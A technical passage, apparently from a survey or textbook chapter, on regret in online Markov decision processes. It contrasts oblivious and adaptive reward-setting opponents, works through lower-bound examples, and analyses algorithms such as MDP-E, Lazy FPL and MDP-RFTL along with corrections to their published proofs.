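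The rival that cuts prices when the shop's shelves are full is adaptive. If the rival knows the shop's ordering rule (the policy) but cannot see its shelves or orders (the trajectory), it counts as oblivious as long as the shop computes the rule from past reward functions alone.

Whether another learning agent is oblivious or adaptive depends on what it learns from. An agent that adjusts to its own rewards is usually adaptive, because those rewards depend on what the first learner did. Dinh and colleagues point out that this is normal when several agents learn at once, since each one's adjustments change the environment the others face.

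Yu and colleagues give two reasons to assume obliviousness anyway. The first is that the learner may face agents that are oblivious, or that are irrational or have unknown or changing aims, so that their behaviour seems arbitrary. This justifies the assumption for oblivious agents but not necessarily for the others. A rival with no consistent aim might copy the shop's stock one week and undercut it the next, which would be hard to predict but would still depend on what the shop did. The model already allows arbitrary reward sequences, so unpredictability alone is not a problem. The obliviousness assumption rules out only rewards that respond to the learner.

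Their second reason is that a single agent among many has little effect on the overall outcome, as with commodity prices or traffic. This is a better argument, but the effect is still not zero. Regret per step is supposed to shrink towards zero as T grows, while a shop's effect on later prices may stay the same size however long it trades. In that case, the assumption is a good approximation when limited accuracy is enough, but it does not justify claiming that regret vanishes completely.

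The argument from large numbers also needs care when many agents use the same algorithm. Suppose a thousand shops compute their ordering rules from the same past prices. The rule they share strongly affects the market, although one shop's luck with sales hardly does. The market price then behaves roughly like an opponent that knows the policy, so each shop can still have low regret. The benchmark also makes sense for each shop, because a single shop would have faced nearly the same prices if it had acted differently. It makes much less sense for a company that owns all thousand, because ordering more across the whole company would have changed the prices.

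Yu and colleagues also mention a mathematical reason to assume an oblivious opponent: without that assumption, no learner can guarantee vanishing regret. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that most no-regret algorithms for online MDPs assume an oblivious opponent that controls only the rewards. Needing the assumption for a guarantee is a good reason to put it in a theorem, but it isn't evidence that a particular market or rival satisfies it.

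*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) adopts the assumption for the same reason. In its setting, nature chooses a person's preference at each step, and an assistant must infer that preference from the person's action. In some games with three possible preferences and two actions to signal them, a nature that adapts to past play forces every learning algorithm to have regret of at least T/6.

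## Why an opponent that sees the learner's state forces linear regret

An opponent that sees the learner's state can make regret grow in proportion to T, whatever algorithm the learner uses. The two-room MDP is enough to prove this.

The learner starts in room L. At each step it chooses a room for the next step, but ends up in the other one 5% of the time. The opponent sees which room the learner is in, then sets the reward to 0 in that room and 1 in the other. The learner has full information, so it sees both rewards afterwards. Even if it also remembers everything, has unlimited computing power and knows the opponent's rule from the start, its total reward is 0, because the room it occupies always has a reward of 0.

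We can compute what "always name L" and "always name R" would have earned on the list of rewards that this produced. The table shows one possible run.

| Step | Learner's room | Paying room | Learner's reward | Expected reward, always L | Expected reward, always R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | R | L | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 3 | R | L | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 4 | L | R | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
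| 5 | R | L | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

At step 1, both policies are in the learner's starting room and earn nothing. From step 2 on, one of them is in the paying room with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, so together they earn 1 per step. Over T steps they earn T − 1, and the better of the two earns at least (T − 1)/2. The learner's regret is therefore at least 500 over 1,001 steps and at least about half a million over a million steps.

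The list of rewards is random because it depends on the learner's path, but this does not weaken the bound. If we choose the better policy separately for each list, it earns at least (T − 1)/2 on every list. If we have to choose one policy for all the lists, the two policies' average totals still add up to T − 1, so one of them earns at least (T − 1)/2 on average.

The bound is also the best possible against this opponent. If the learner names a room by flipping a fair coin, then after the first step the rewarding room is also a fair coin toss, and every stationary policy has an expected reward of ½ per step on such a list. For T = 1,001, this learner's regret is exactly 500 against any policy chosen before the coin flips. A predictable learner does worse; if it always names L, room R is empty 95% of the time, and "always name R" would have earned 0.905 per step.

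One may object to the benchmark because nobody could have earned this, since the opponent would have moved the reward away from them too, but this objection does not affect the proof.

### Weaker opponents

An opponent that sees only past steps, as in the model of Yu and colleagues, does nearly as much damage. It puts the reward in the room that the learner did not just name, and the learner collects it only by slipping, on 5% of steps. The comparison policies still earn 1 between them at every step after the first, so regret is at least

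(0.5 − 0.05)(T − 1),

which is 450 for T = 1,001. With a slip probability of p, the factor is ½ − p. It falls to zero at p = ½, where naming a room has no effect on where the learner goes and so tells the opponent nothing.

Even an opponent that rarely reacts causes linear regret. Suppose it looks at the learner's room on a random 1% of steps and tosses a coin to choose the paying room on the others. The learner expects ½ on the coin-toss steps and gets nothing on the rest, while the better comparison policy still expects at least ½ per step overall. Regret is then at least 0.005 per step, however many steps there are. That is only 5 after 1,001 steps, which a learner could easily overlook among the random fluctuations, but it is 5,000 after a million steps.

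More rooms make the problem worse. With ten rooms, the opponent can give a reward of 1 in each of the nine empty rooms. If slips are equally likely to lead to any of the other rooms, the ten policies that each always name one room earn a total of 9 per step, so the best of them averages at least 0.9 per step while the learner earns nothing.

### Which premise does the damage

The proof rests on four premises:

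1. When the opponent sets the rewards for a step, it knows which room the learner is in.
2. It pays 0 in that room and 1 in the other.
3. Regret keeps this list of rewards fixed and recomputes only the rooms that the comparison policy would have visited.
4. After the first step, the chances that "always L" and "always R" are in the paying room add up to 1.

The fourth is a harmless fact about the MDP. Every stationary policy in the two rooms mixes, the slowest with τ of about 9.5, and under the two policies in the proof, the starting room no longer affects the state distribution after one step. The result therefore does not depend on slow mixing or on a trap that the learner cannot leave. Regret is also linear under the steady-state definition, because the average rewards of the two rooms add up to 1 and the better policy's long-run average is therefore at least ½.

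The second premise only describes how the opponent uses its knowledge, and an opponent in the experts problem can also choose its rewards to hurt the learner. The third premise holds in the experts problem too, since the learner is compared with a fixed action on the rewards that actually occurred. Yet Hedge has regret of order √T in that problem against every adaptive opponent.

That leaves the first premise, on which the two problems differ. In the experts problem, the reward at step t depends on the action a_t, and the opponent must set the rewards before it sees a_t. In the two rooms, the reward at step t depends on the room, which the learner chose with a_(t−1), apart from slips. The opponent has already seen that action when it sets r_t. Even if the learner randomises, the opponent sees the outcome of the draw before setting the reward for it.

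In the experts problem, an opponent that saw a_t before choosing the losses would be just as damaging, but the rules forbid this. In an MDP, the rules allow an opponent that sees the state to gain the same advantage, because the state at step t shows the result of a draw made at step t − 1.

### Hiding the latest action

If this diagnosis is right, hiding that one draw from the opponent should bring low regret back. We can test this by changing one rule of the two-room game. When the opponent sets r_t, it can see all the learner's rooms up to step t − 1 and all its actions up to step t − 2, but not a_(t−1) or the current room. The opponent is still adaptive because it can react to that earlier history.

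A learner who named L at step t − 1 now has an expected reward at step t of

g_t(L) = 0.95 r_t(L) + 0.05 r_t(R),

and g_t(R) is the same with the rooms exchanged. The learner names a room without knowing r_t, and the opponent sets r_t without knowing which room the learner named. This is a repeated game with simultaneous moves. For such games, as Mannor and Shimkin (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Repeated Matrix Games with Variable Stage Duration*, recount, James Hannan gave a strategy in 1957 whose average regret after n rounds is of order 1/√n, without any prior knowledge of the opponent's strategy.

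One complication remains. When the learner chooses a_t, it has not yet seen r_t, which determines how good its previous choice was, so its information is one round late. Two copies of Hedge solve this:

1. One copy names the room at odd steps, and the other at even steps.
2. Each copy treats L and R as its two actions and g_t(L) and g_t(R) as their rewards.
3. By the time a copy has to choose again, two steps later, the learner has seen the rewards that decide how its last choice turned out.

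For T = 1,001, there are 1,000 choices that affect a later reward, so each of the two copies makes 500. Hedge's regret bound of √(n ln A / 2), with n = 500 and A = 2, is about 13 for each copy. The combined bound is about 26, or in general √((T − 1) ln 2). As in the experts problem, the bound holds against an adaptive opponent because each copy's probabilities depend only on past rewards and the opponent sets the payment before seeing the draw.

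So far the learner has been compared only with "always L" and "always R", but no other stationary policy can do much better than both. In the long run, every stationary policy is in L between 5% and 95% of the time, so its stationary distribution is a weighted average of the distributions for "always L" and "always R". Its steady-state total therefore cannot exceed the better of their steady-state totals. Its actual total can exceed its steady-state total by at most 2τ + 2, which is about 21, and the first step adds at most 1 more.

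Regret against all stationary policies is then at most about 48 for T = 1,001, down from at least 500. For T = 100,001, it is at most about 285, down from at least 50,000. Hiding a single action from the opponent therefore reduces regret from linear to order √T. The opponent in this game does not need to be oblivious, as long as it cannot see the draw that determines the payoff.

### The three-state example

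Yu and colleagues proved the impossibility with a different MDP, in which the learner chooses "left" or "right". From state 1, left leads to state 2 and right leads to state 3, each with probability 1 − p. With the small remaining probability p, the learner stays in state 1. From states 2 and 3 it always returns to state 1, whichever action it takes. If p were zero, the learner would be in state 1 at every other step, and the MDP would be periodic.

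The opponent puts a reward of 1 in state 2 if the learner's last action was right, and in state 3 if it was left. The learner can be in state 2 only after going left, when the reward is in state 3, and in state 3 only after going right, when the reward is in state 2. If its move fails, it is in state 1, which never has a reward. So the learner's total reward is 0, even though the opponent sees only the last action and not the current state. In the two-room example, the learner averaged a reward of 0.05 per step against an opponent with the same information, because a failed move put it in the room with the reward.

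To show how large the regret is, Yu and colleagues give a lower bound of ½ − p for the better of "always left" and "always right". They print it beside a sum over all T steps, but it must be an average per step, since a total that small would not make regret linear. Even as an average, the bound is too high for some learners.

Both comparison policies spend a fraction (1 − p)/(2 − p) of their time in a side state, slightly less than half. Suppose the opponent sees the learner's left or right action in every state, including the side states, where the action has no effect. Then exactly one side state gives a reward at each step after the first, and the two policies together collect (1 − p)/(2 − p) per step. The better policy is guaranteed only half of this, which for p = 0.05 is 0.244 per step rather than 0.45. A learner that chooses left and right with equal probability holds the benchmark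 to this level, so its regret is about ¼ per step.

The printed figure is correct for a learner that always goes the same way. If it always goes left, state 3 gives a reward at every step, and "always right" would have earned 0.487. The example can also be read to mean that the opponent responds only to actions taken in state 1. A side state then gives a reward on only about half the steps, and the guarantee falls to about ⅛ per step in the long run. All these numbers are positive and do not shrink with T, so the conclusion of Yu and colleagues still holds with a smaller constant.

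The three-state MDP also shows that hiding the learner's latest action from the opponent does not always prevent linear regret. Suppose the opponent cannot see a_(t−1) or the current state, but knows the learner's state at step t − 1. If that was a side state, the learner must now be in state 1, so the opponent can set the reward to 1 in both side states without the learner receiving it. If it was state 1, the opponent sets every reward to 0. The learner again receives 0 at every step.

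The policy "always left" starts in sync with the learner, moving to a side state and back on the same steps. But its moves fail at different times from the learner's, so eventually the two are out of sync on about half the steps, and the policy collects the reward on many of them. For p = 0.05, it earns about 0.24 per step in the long run, and regret is again linear.

The learner can't defend itself here, because nothing it does affects when it returns to state 1. In the two rooms, one new draw almost completely determines the learner's position, whereas in the three-state MDP the position also depends on older events that the opponent has seen. Hiding more of the recent past from the opponent helps, but each further hidden step reduces the value of what the opponent knows about the learner's timing by only a fraction p.

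### Earlier results for games with states

Mannor and Shimkin (2003), in *The Empirical Bayes Envelope and Regret Minimization in Competitive Markov Decision Processes*, had already found that low regret is not always possible in stochastic games, a more general setting where a second player's actions may affect both the rewards and the transitions of an MDP. They assumed that play can always return to some fixed state, so the learner could not be trapped.

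Their benchmark is what the learner could have earned against an opponent that always chooses its actions at random, with the same frequencies the real opponent used in each state. It does not preserve the order of the rewards. In general, no learner can be sure of earning as much as this benchmark.

This result and the two-room proof use different benchmarks, which can give opposite answers. In the two-room game, the opponent always rewards R when the learner is in L, and L when the learner is in R. The imagined opponent would do the same, so the best possible reward against it is 0, and the learner has no regret by the 2003 measure. Yu and colleagues call their counterexample stronger than the one from 2003 because they trace the earlier failure to rewards that the learner could not observe, whereas in their example the learner sees every reward and still fails. Since the benchmarks differ,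 neither result is simply a special case of the other.

In 2003, Mannor and Shimkin found an exception in games where only the opponent affects the transitions. Yu and colleagues explain that the learner can then run a separate no-regret algorithm in each state. This is consistent with the explanation of the two-room example. If the learner's actions don't affect the next state, each action affects only the immediate reward, which the opponent has to set without seeing the action, so each state is a separate experts problem.

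In their 2007 paper, Mannor and Shimkin give a simpler example, in which the only thing that past actions leave behind is the time they took. At each stage the learner picks a row and the opponent picks a column at the same moment. The learner wants a high reward per unit of time. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the game is:

| Learner's choice | Time taken | Reward if column 1 | Reward if column 2 |
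|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0 |

The opponent plays column 1 for N stages and then column 2 for N stages. After the first N stages, the best fixed row is row 2, which has earned 0.2/3, or about 0.067, per unit of time. To match that, the learner must play row 2 almost throughout those stages, which takes 3N units of time. Even if it then switches to row 1 and collects 1 at every remaining stage, it ends with a reward of 1.2N in 4N units of time, or 0.3 per unit. Playing row 1 from the beginning would have earned N in 2N units, or 0.5 per unit, but a learner who does this has earned nothing after the first N stages. Every learner therefore has substantial regret either after the first N stages or at the end, and the opponent can repeat the pattern with ever larger N.

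Mannor and Shimkin point out that the opponent could announce this plan beforehand without changing the result, so the regret does not come from ignorance of the opponent's strategy. The opponent fixes which column it plays at each stage in advance, but the learner's actions determine when each stage begins. Column 2 arrives after N units of time if the learner plays row 1, and after 3N if it plays row 2. If each unit of time is treated as a step of an MDP, the rewards therefore depend on the learner's earlier actions. When only the opponent's choices affect how long a stage lasts, this dependence disappears, and Mannor and Shimkin show that a learner can again have vanishing regret.

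Yang and Wang cite the 2003 and 2009 papers together as showing that sublinear regret requires rewards chosen obliviously. This is a fair summary if it means that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret against every adaptive opponent in every MDP that mixes. It is too strong if it means that sublinear regret is impossible in each particular game with an adaptive opponent, because the two-room learner does well against one that cannot see its latest action. The summary also omits that the two papers use different benchmarks.

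### A minimax explanation

Guan and colleagues approach the question through minimax regret, the regret when both the learner and the opponent play as well as they can. One way to calculate it is to work backwards from the last step, where the learner chooses the action probabilities that give it the best result against the worst possible reward function. At each earlier step, the learner chooses in the same way, but counts both the immediate reward and the value of what follows.

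The regret analysis is much easier if the current state and the past reward functions are all that matters about the past. Guan and colleagues argue that an adaptive opponent rules out this simplification. Because the opponent's rewards may depend on every state the learner has visited, they cannot replace an average conditioned on the whole path with one conditioned on only the current state. Their general regret bound therefore does not carry over to an adaptive opponent.

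This explains why a method of proof fails, but it doesn't prove that low regret is impossible. For that, Guan and colleagues rely on the example from Yu and colleagues. In the two rooms, the opponent looks only at the current room, so dependence on the whole path isn't what hurts the learner there.

The proof depends on the opponent choosing the rewards after chance has placed the learner. A coin-flipping learner therefore loses ½ at every step after the first, for a total of (T − 1)/2.

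Guan and colleagues' backward calculation takes the worst reward function separately for each current state. This describes an opponent who sees the state, although they assume an oblivious one. For the two-room MDP, the calculation gives a value of at least T/2 under their steady-state benchmark, since the opponent can always reward the empty room. It therefore can't be the minimax regret against an oblivious opponent, which grows only like √T in this MDP. Their algorithms avoid this problem because they are derived from a different condition, which compares long-run averages and does not involve the learner's current state.

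### An apparent exception

The regret bound of Rivera Cardoso and colleagues, whose opponent may see the current state, seems to contradict the two-room proof. It is of order

τ + √(τT(ln S + ln A)) ln T.

The two-room MDP satisfies the paper's mixing assumption. Whatever the constant factor in the bound, this expression falls below (T − 1)/2 for large enough T, so the bound cannot hold for the opponent the paper describes.

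The proof divides the regret into three differences. The first is between the comparison policy's actual total reward and its steady-state total, and the second is between the steady-state totals of the comparison policy and the learner. Both can be bounded for any sequence of rewards, including one produced by an adaptive opponent. Against such an opponent, the proof fails at the third difference, which is between the learner's steady-state total and what it actually earned.

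The proof calculates what the learner earned by averaging r_t over the learner's state distribution, as if r_t did not depend on where the learner is. Against the two-room opponent, the lemma that relies on this step fails. For a learner that never changes its policy, the lemma limits the difference between the steady-state total and the actual total to 20 in the two-room MDP, however long the run. The coin-flipper is such a learner, but its steady-state total is T/2 and its actual total is 0, so the difference is 500.5 for T = 1,001.

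The next lines of the proof make a related assumption, that the learner's policies are fixed in advance. Under this assumption, the learner's state distribution is the starting distribution multiplied by the transition matrices of its successive policies. But the algorithm computes its policies from past rewards. If those rewards carry information about the learner's past states, the current policy is correlated with those states, and the product of matrices no longer gives the right distribution.

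The theorem refers only to "an arbitrary sequence of rewards". If that means a sequence fixed in advance, both steps are valid, and only the description of an opponent that reacts to the learner's state has to be dropped.

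## How oblivious rewards make vanishing regret possible

Several algorithms have regret that grows more slowly than T when the opponent is oblivious, the learner knows the fixed transition probabilities, and every stationary policy mixes. Because the opponent is oblivious, the learner's expected reward at step t is the average of r_t over d_t, the distribution of its state and action at that step. The proofs for these algorithms all use this identity. For a stationary policy, Yu and colleagues prove a slightly more general version, in which the reward function and the state-action distribution may come from different steps.

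Under full information, this identity means that the rewards, the algorithm and the transition probabilities determine the learner's expected regret. The rewards are a fixed list, and the learner computes its policies π_1, π_2, … from past rewards, so the policies are fixed too. Together with the transition probabilities, they determine d_t. In the two-room MDP, for example, a learner that names L with probability q is in L at the next step with probability 0.05 + 0.9q, whatever happened before. This argument fails against the opponent that rewards only the empty room, because its rewards depend on where the learner is.

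### Splitting the regret into three parts

Even against an oblivious opponent, a learner that adopts a good policy does not start earning that policy's long-run reward at once, as in the shop manager's case. Even-Dar and colleagues first solve an idealised problem in which the learner does earn it at once, and then bound the error this introduces. The 2017 paper *Fast rates for online learning in Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* uses the same idealisation for a special class of MDPs.

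Let ρ_t(π) be the long-run average reward of policy π if the reward function stayed at r_t forever. When L pays 1 and R pays 0, ρ_t is 0.95 for "always name L" and 0.5 for "stay". The regret against a comparison policy π is then the sum of three quantities:

- **Start-up error:** the expected total reward of π, minus Σ ρ_t(π).
- **Idealised regret:** Σ ρ_t(π) − Σ ρ_t(π_t).
- **Lag:** Σ ρ_t(π_t), minus the learner's expected total reward.

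The start-up error is at most 2τ + 2, by the same mixing calculation that showed the different versions of regret to be nearly equal. The idealised regret is the regret in a problem without states, where the learner picks a policy and immediately receives its long-run reward. The lag arises because the learner's current state still depends on its earlier policies.

### Why the policy has to change slowly

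A learner that does very well in the idealised problem can do very badly in the real one. Suppose L gives the reward on odd steps and R on even steps, and a learner that starts in L names L on odd steps and R on even steps. Its current policy always favours the rewarding room, so Σ ρ_t(π_t) is 950 over 1,000 steps. But after the first step, the room it occupies depends on the room it named one step earlier, which is no longer the rewarding one. It earns 1 at the first step and 0.05 at each later step, for a total of about 51. Its idealised regret is −450, its lag is 899, and its actual regret is about +450.

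To rule this out, the learner must limit how much its policy changes. Let c be the largest change from one step to the next, adding up the absolute changes in the action probabilities in whichever state has the largest sum. Neu and colleagues show that a change of c moves the policy's stationary distribution by at most (τ + 1)c. At each step, mixing also shrinks the distance between the learner's actual state distribution and the stationary one by a factor of e^(−1/τ). These two effects balance at a distance of at most (τ + 1)²c. Allowing for the initial distance, which fades, the lag over the whole run is at most

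2τ + 2 + (τ + 1)²cT.

So c must be of order 1/√T for the lag to be of order √T. In the two rooms, (τ + 1)² is about 110, so this bound guarantees a lag of at most 0.01 per step only if the policy changes by less than about 0.0001 at a time.

Hedge meets this requirement because its probabilities change slowly. If the gains it receives are at most K in absolute value, its probabilities change by at most ηK in one step, where η is the learning rate, and the η that gives low regret is of order 1/√T.

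### MDP-E: an experts algorithm in every state

Even-Dar and colleagues' algorithm, MDP-E, avoids keeping a weight for each of the A^S deterministic policies. It runs a separate experts algorithm, such as Hedge, in each state:

1. The experts algorithm in each state s gives probabilities for the actions there. Together these form the policy π_t.
2. The learner acts according to π_t in its current state, then sees the whole of r_t.
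3. It computes an action value Q_t(s, a) for every state and action.
4. The experts algorithm in state s treats the values Q_t(s, a) as the gains of its actions and updates its weights.

The action value measures how much better or worse than average it is to take action a in state s once and follow π_t afterwards, with the reward function held at r_t. Formally, it is the expected sum of the differences between each future reward and ρ_t(π_t). The sum is finite because the starting point matters less and less as the chain mixes. If V_t(s) is the average of Q_t(s, a) over the learner's own action probabilities, then

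Q_t(s, a) = r_t(s, a) − ρ_t(π_t) + Σ P(s' | s, a) V_t(s').

Suppose the reward is 1 in L and 0 in R, and the learner chooses which room to name by flipping a coin. Being in L now is worth 0.5 more than average and being in R is worth 0.5 less, because after the next coin flip the learner is equally likely to be in either room. Naming L therefore adds 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.45 to the value and naming R subtracts 0.45, so in both rooms the action value of naming L is 0.9 higher. The immediate reward r_t is the same for both names, so an experts algorithm that received only r_t would never learn to prefer either.

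Why are action values the right gains? The answer is an identity for the difference between the long-run rewards of two policies. For the comparison policy π and the learner's policy π_t,

ρ_t(π) − ρ_t(π_t) = Σ_s d_π(s) Σ_a π(a | s) [ Q_t(s, a) − V_t(s) ].

The identity follows from averaging both sides of the formula for Q_t over a state s drawn from π's stationary distribution d_π and an action a drawn from π. The average of r_t(s, a) is ρ_t(π). Because d_π is stationary under π, the next state s' also has distribution d_π, so V_t(s') has the same average as V_t(s). The average of Q_t is therefore ρ_t(π) − ρ_t(π_t) plus the average of V_t, which rearranges to the identity. In the example, "always name L" gains 0.45 over the coin-flipper in either room, which matches ρ_t(π) − ρ_t(π_t) = 0.95 − 0.5.

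Summing the identity over time expresses MDP-E's idealised regret as a weighted average over states. Each state contributes the regret of its experts algorithm against the action probabilities π uses there, with weight d_π(s). The weights stay fixed because the transition probabilities do, so the average is small if every state's regret is small. It does not scale with the number of states because the weights add up to 1.

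The gains Q_t depend on the learner's own policy, so the gains each state's algorithm receives depend on its earlier probabilities. Hedge's bound still holds when the gains depend on the probabilities.

A regret bound that does not depend on the number of states S can still be larger than one that does. Action values can be as large as 2τ + 3, so the bound on the idealised regret of MDP-E is (2τ + 3)√(2T ln A). Hedge with every deterministic policy as an expert would have an idealised regret of at most √(TS ln A / 2). For τ = 9.5, MDP-E has the smaller bound only when there are more than about 1,900 states. In smaller problems, its advantage is that it is practical to compute, whereas Hedge would have to keep a weight for each of the A^S policies.

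Neu and colleagues put the pieces together for Hedge with learning rate η:

regret ≤ 4(τ + 1) + (ln A)/η + ηT(2τ + 3)(2τ² + 6τ + 5)/2.

A small η slows learning, and a large η increases both the idealised regret and the lag. The best choice gives

regret ≤ 4(τ + 1) + √(2T(2τ + 3)(2τ² + 6τ + 5) ln A),

which for large τ is roughly 2τ^(3/2) √(2T ln A).

This theorem corrects the original one, whose main term was 4τ² √(T ln A). Neu and colleagues found that the earlier proof did not account for negative action values. It also assumed that an experts algorithm changes at the same speed regardless of the size of its gains, but gains of order τ move the weights faster than gains of order 1. Fixing these mistakes led to a better bound.

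Each state's algorithm in MDP-E depends on values computed from the whole policy. Kash, Reyzin and Yu (2024) show that independent bandit learners, one in each state, can succeed together without sharing such estimates if the MDP is ergodic and mixes fast. Their result applies to discounted infinite-horizon MDPs, where later rewards count for less.

### Following a perturbed leader in phases

Yu and colleagues control the lag differently. Their Lazy FPL algorithm (FPL stands for "follow the perturbed leader") keeps one policy for a whole phase, and the phases grow longer:

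1. Phase m lasts m^(1/3−ε) steps, rounded up, where ε is a small positive number.
2. At the start of a phase, the learner averages all the reward functions from earlier phases. It then solves a linear program to find the value h(s) of each state under the best policy for that average.
3. In state s, it gives each action a score: the average past reward of (s, a), plus the expected value of h at the next state, plus fresh random noise.
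4. It takes the action with the highest score.

The range of the noise shrinks like one over the square root of the number of steps so far. Within a phase, the noise has the same distribution at every step, so the learner follows a single randomised stationary policy. When ε is close to zero, phase 1,000 lasts ten steps and ends about 8,000 steps into the run. By then the learner has solved about 1,000 linear programs, and it solves them less and less often afterwards. The algorithm does not need to know T in advance.

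The proof adds up the learner's losses in each phase. The learner loses at most 2eτ while its state distribution settles. It also loses reward because it chose its policy before seeing the phase's rewards. To bound this loss, Yu and colleagues compare that policy with the next one, which takes those rewards into account, and use the noise to show that the two are similar. The resulting bound is 2(S + 3)A²τ ln T + 4e per phase. The noise itself adds a loss of at most 2A. None of these losses grows faster than ln T, and there are at most (4/3)T^(3/4+ε) phases, so the expected regret per step is of order T^(−1/4+ε), up to a logarithmic factor.

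With longer phases, there would be fewer of them, but each would bring in more new rewards at once. The policy then changes by an amount proportional to the phase's length divided by √T, and this change affects the learner for the whole phase. The resulting loss per phase is therefore proportional to the length squared over √T. It stays bounded only while phases are no longer than about T^(1/4), which is the length Yu and colleagues use.

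A variant uses phases of equal length, about T^(1/3) each, and keeps a weight for each of the A^S deterministic policies. Its regret is of order T^(2/3), which is lower than Lazy FPL's, but the number of weights makes it impractical for large problems.

Lazy FPL has a slower rate than MDP-E, but Yu and colleagues prove more about the reward the learner actually receives. The probability that its average reward over T steps falls short of its expectation by more than δ is at most

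exp(−(5/8) δ² T^(3/4−5ε/3)).

For small ε, these probabilities have a finite sum over all T. The Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that, with probability one, such a shortfall happens for only finitely many T. Since this is true for every δ > 0, the realised regret per step has no positive limit along any subsequence.

One step in that proof needs a small correction. It assumes that the shortfall in each phase has mean zero given everything that happened before. But the state in which a phase begins depends on the past and affects the expected reward until the chain mixes, so the mean can differ from zero by up to a constant multiple of τ. Since there are only about T^(3/4+ε) phases, the total error divided by T still goes to zero, and the conclusion holds.

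Yu and colleagues also replace the linear program with Q-learning, which estimates action values from observed transitions. The resulting algorithm, Q-FPL, does not require the transition probabilities. They state that its regret per step still tends to zero with probability one.

### Choosing how often to visit each state

Guan and colleagues distinguish algorithms that compute value functions, such as MDP-E, from those that turn the problem into online linear optimisation. The second kind represents a policy by its occupancy measure μ, where μ(s, a) is the long-run fraction of steps on which the policy visits state s and takes action a. The policy's long-run reward is then Σ r_t(s, a) μ(s, a), which is linear in μ.

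A list of numbers μ is the occupancy measure of some stationary policy when its entries are non-negative, add up to 1, and satisfy

Σ_(s,a) μ(s, a) P(s' | s, a) = Σ_a μ(s', a)

for every state s'. This last condition means that the learner enters s' as often as it is there. Dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s recovers the probability of action a in that state.

In the two rooms, "always name L" has μ = 0.95 for naming L in L and 0.05 for naming L in R. "Always name R" has the same values with the rooms swapped. Averaging the two measures gives, in each room, 0.475 for naming the current room and 0.025 for naming the other one. The corresponding policy names the current room 95% of the time, which is quite different from flipping a coin between the two original policies. Its long-run reward is still exactly halfway between theirs for any reward function.

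Rivera Cardoso and colleagues use this linearity in an algorithm called MDP-RFTL, for "regularised follow the leader":

1. The learner derives its policy from its current occupancy measure μ_t and acts.
2. It sees r_t and updates the average of all past reward functions.
3. It chooses as μ_(t+1) the occupancy measure with the highest average past reward plus λ times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the state-action pairs.

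Without the entropy bonus, the learner would simply follow the leader and could jump between deterministic policies. With it, the choice changes gradually. After t steps, one new reward function moves the average by at most about 1/t, and μ by an amount of order 1/(λt). These changes add up to order (ln T)/λ over the whole run, and mixing turns them into a lag of order τ(ln T)/λ. The bonus itself costs at most λT ln(SA), because the entropy cannot exceed ln(SA). With λ of order √(τ/(T ln(SA))), this gives the regret bound mentioned earlier, of order

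τ + √(τT(ln S + ln A)) ln T.

The theorem allows rewards between −1 and 1, so it covers rewards between 0 and 1 as well.

The bound grows more slowly with τ than MDP-E's for two reasons. First, the gains are ordinary rewards, whereas MDP-E uses action values that grow with τ. Second, the learner controls its stationary distribution directly, which avoids the factor of τ + 1 that arises when a change of policy moves that distribution. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues calculate an improvement of τ^(3/2) over Even-Dar and colleagues' original bound. Compared with the corrected bound, the improvement is a factor of τ, but the new bound includes the ln S and an extra ln T.

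The proof has a gap, but it is easy to fill. The algorithm keeps every entry of μ above a tiny number δ, because the slope of the entropy is infinite at zero. The proof calculates the reward lost to this restriction but ignores the condition on entering and leaving states, which a small adjustment to individual entries can violate. If there is an occupancy measure whose entries are all positive, mixing a little of it into the best one satisfies both conditions, and the loss is still negligible for large T.

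*Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Changing Cost Sequences* (Dick, Gyorgy and Szepesvari, 2014) had already used a linear formulation. Rivera Cardoso and colleagues believe that a central lemma in that paper is wrong, because it multiplies a vector with one entry per state by a vector with one entry per state-action pair. The mismatch could also be a slip in notation, so on its own it is weak evidence against the result.

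### How long a run the bounds need

The table gives the bounds under full information. The last column evaluates them for the two-room MDP with a million steps. A bound of 1 or more per step is uninformative, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| Algorithm | Bound on total expected regret | Two rooms, per step |
|---|---|---|
| MDP-E, as corrected by Neu and colleagues | 4(τ + 1) + √(2T(2τ + 3)(2τ² + 6τ + 5) ln A) | 0.086 |
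| Lazy FPL, Yu and colleagues | (4/3)(2eτ + 2A + 4e + 1 + 2(S + 3)A²τ ln T) T^(3/4+ε) | 224 or more |
| MDP-RFTL, Rivera Cardoso and colleagues | order τ + √(τT(ln S + ln A)) ln T | 0.44 |

The figure for MDP-RFTL uses the constants in the last lines of its proof. Its bound grows more slowly with τ than the MDP-E bound, but the logarithm and the constants make it about five times as large here. With two states, two actions and a million steps, the MDP-RFTL bound is smaller only when τ exceeds about 50. The Lazy FPL bound falls below 1 only after more than 10^17 steps.

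For the two rooms, the MDP-E bound is 42 + 86√T. It exceeds T, and is therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 7,500. Guaranteeing regret of 0.1 per step takes about 740,000 steps, and 0.01 takes about 74 million. The bound is weaker for a shop with ten possible order sizes and a stock level whose mixing time is τ = 20 days. There it is 84 + 428√T, which is uninformative for the first 183,000 days, or about 500 years.

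These are worst-case guarantees over all MDPs with a given τ and A, and the algorithm can do much better in a particular one. In the two rooms, naming L is better than naming R by 0.9(r_t(L) − r_t(R)), whichever room the learner is in, so the experts algorithms in both rooms always give L and R the same probabilities. The learner's state distribution therefore matches a new policy's stationary distribution after one step, even though τ is 9.5.

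We can redo the calculation with this knowledge. The idealised regret is at most (ln 2)/η + 0.101ηT, and the lag is at most 0.203ηT + ½. With the best η and a start-up error of at most 21, the regret is at most about

22 + 0.92√T.

This guarantees regret of at most 0.1 per step after about 400 steps, while the general bound requires 740,000. The general bound is so much larger mainly because it also covers policies that settle slowly, such as "stay" and "switch", and MDP-E never uses policies close to these in this example.

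In general, no algorithm can guarantee regret that grows more slowly than √T. The experts problem is an online MDP with a single state, so its lower bound of order √(T ln A) applies here too. The regret of MDP-E therefore grows with T at the best possible rate, and that of MDP-RFTL matches this rate up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound does not involve τ, so it does not show how much regret slow mixing must cause.

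### Seeing only the reward received

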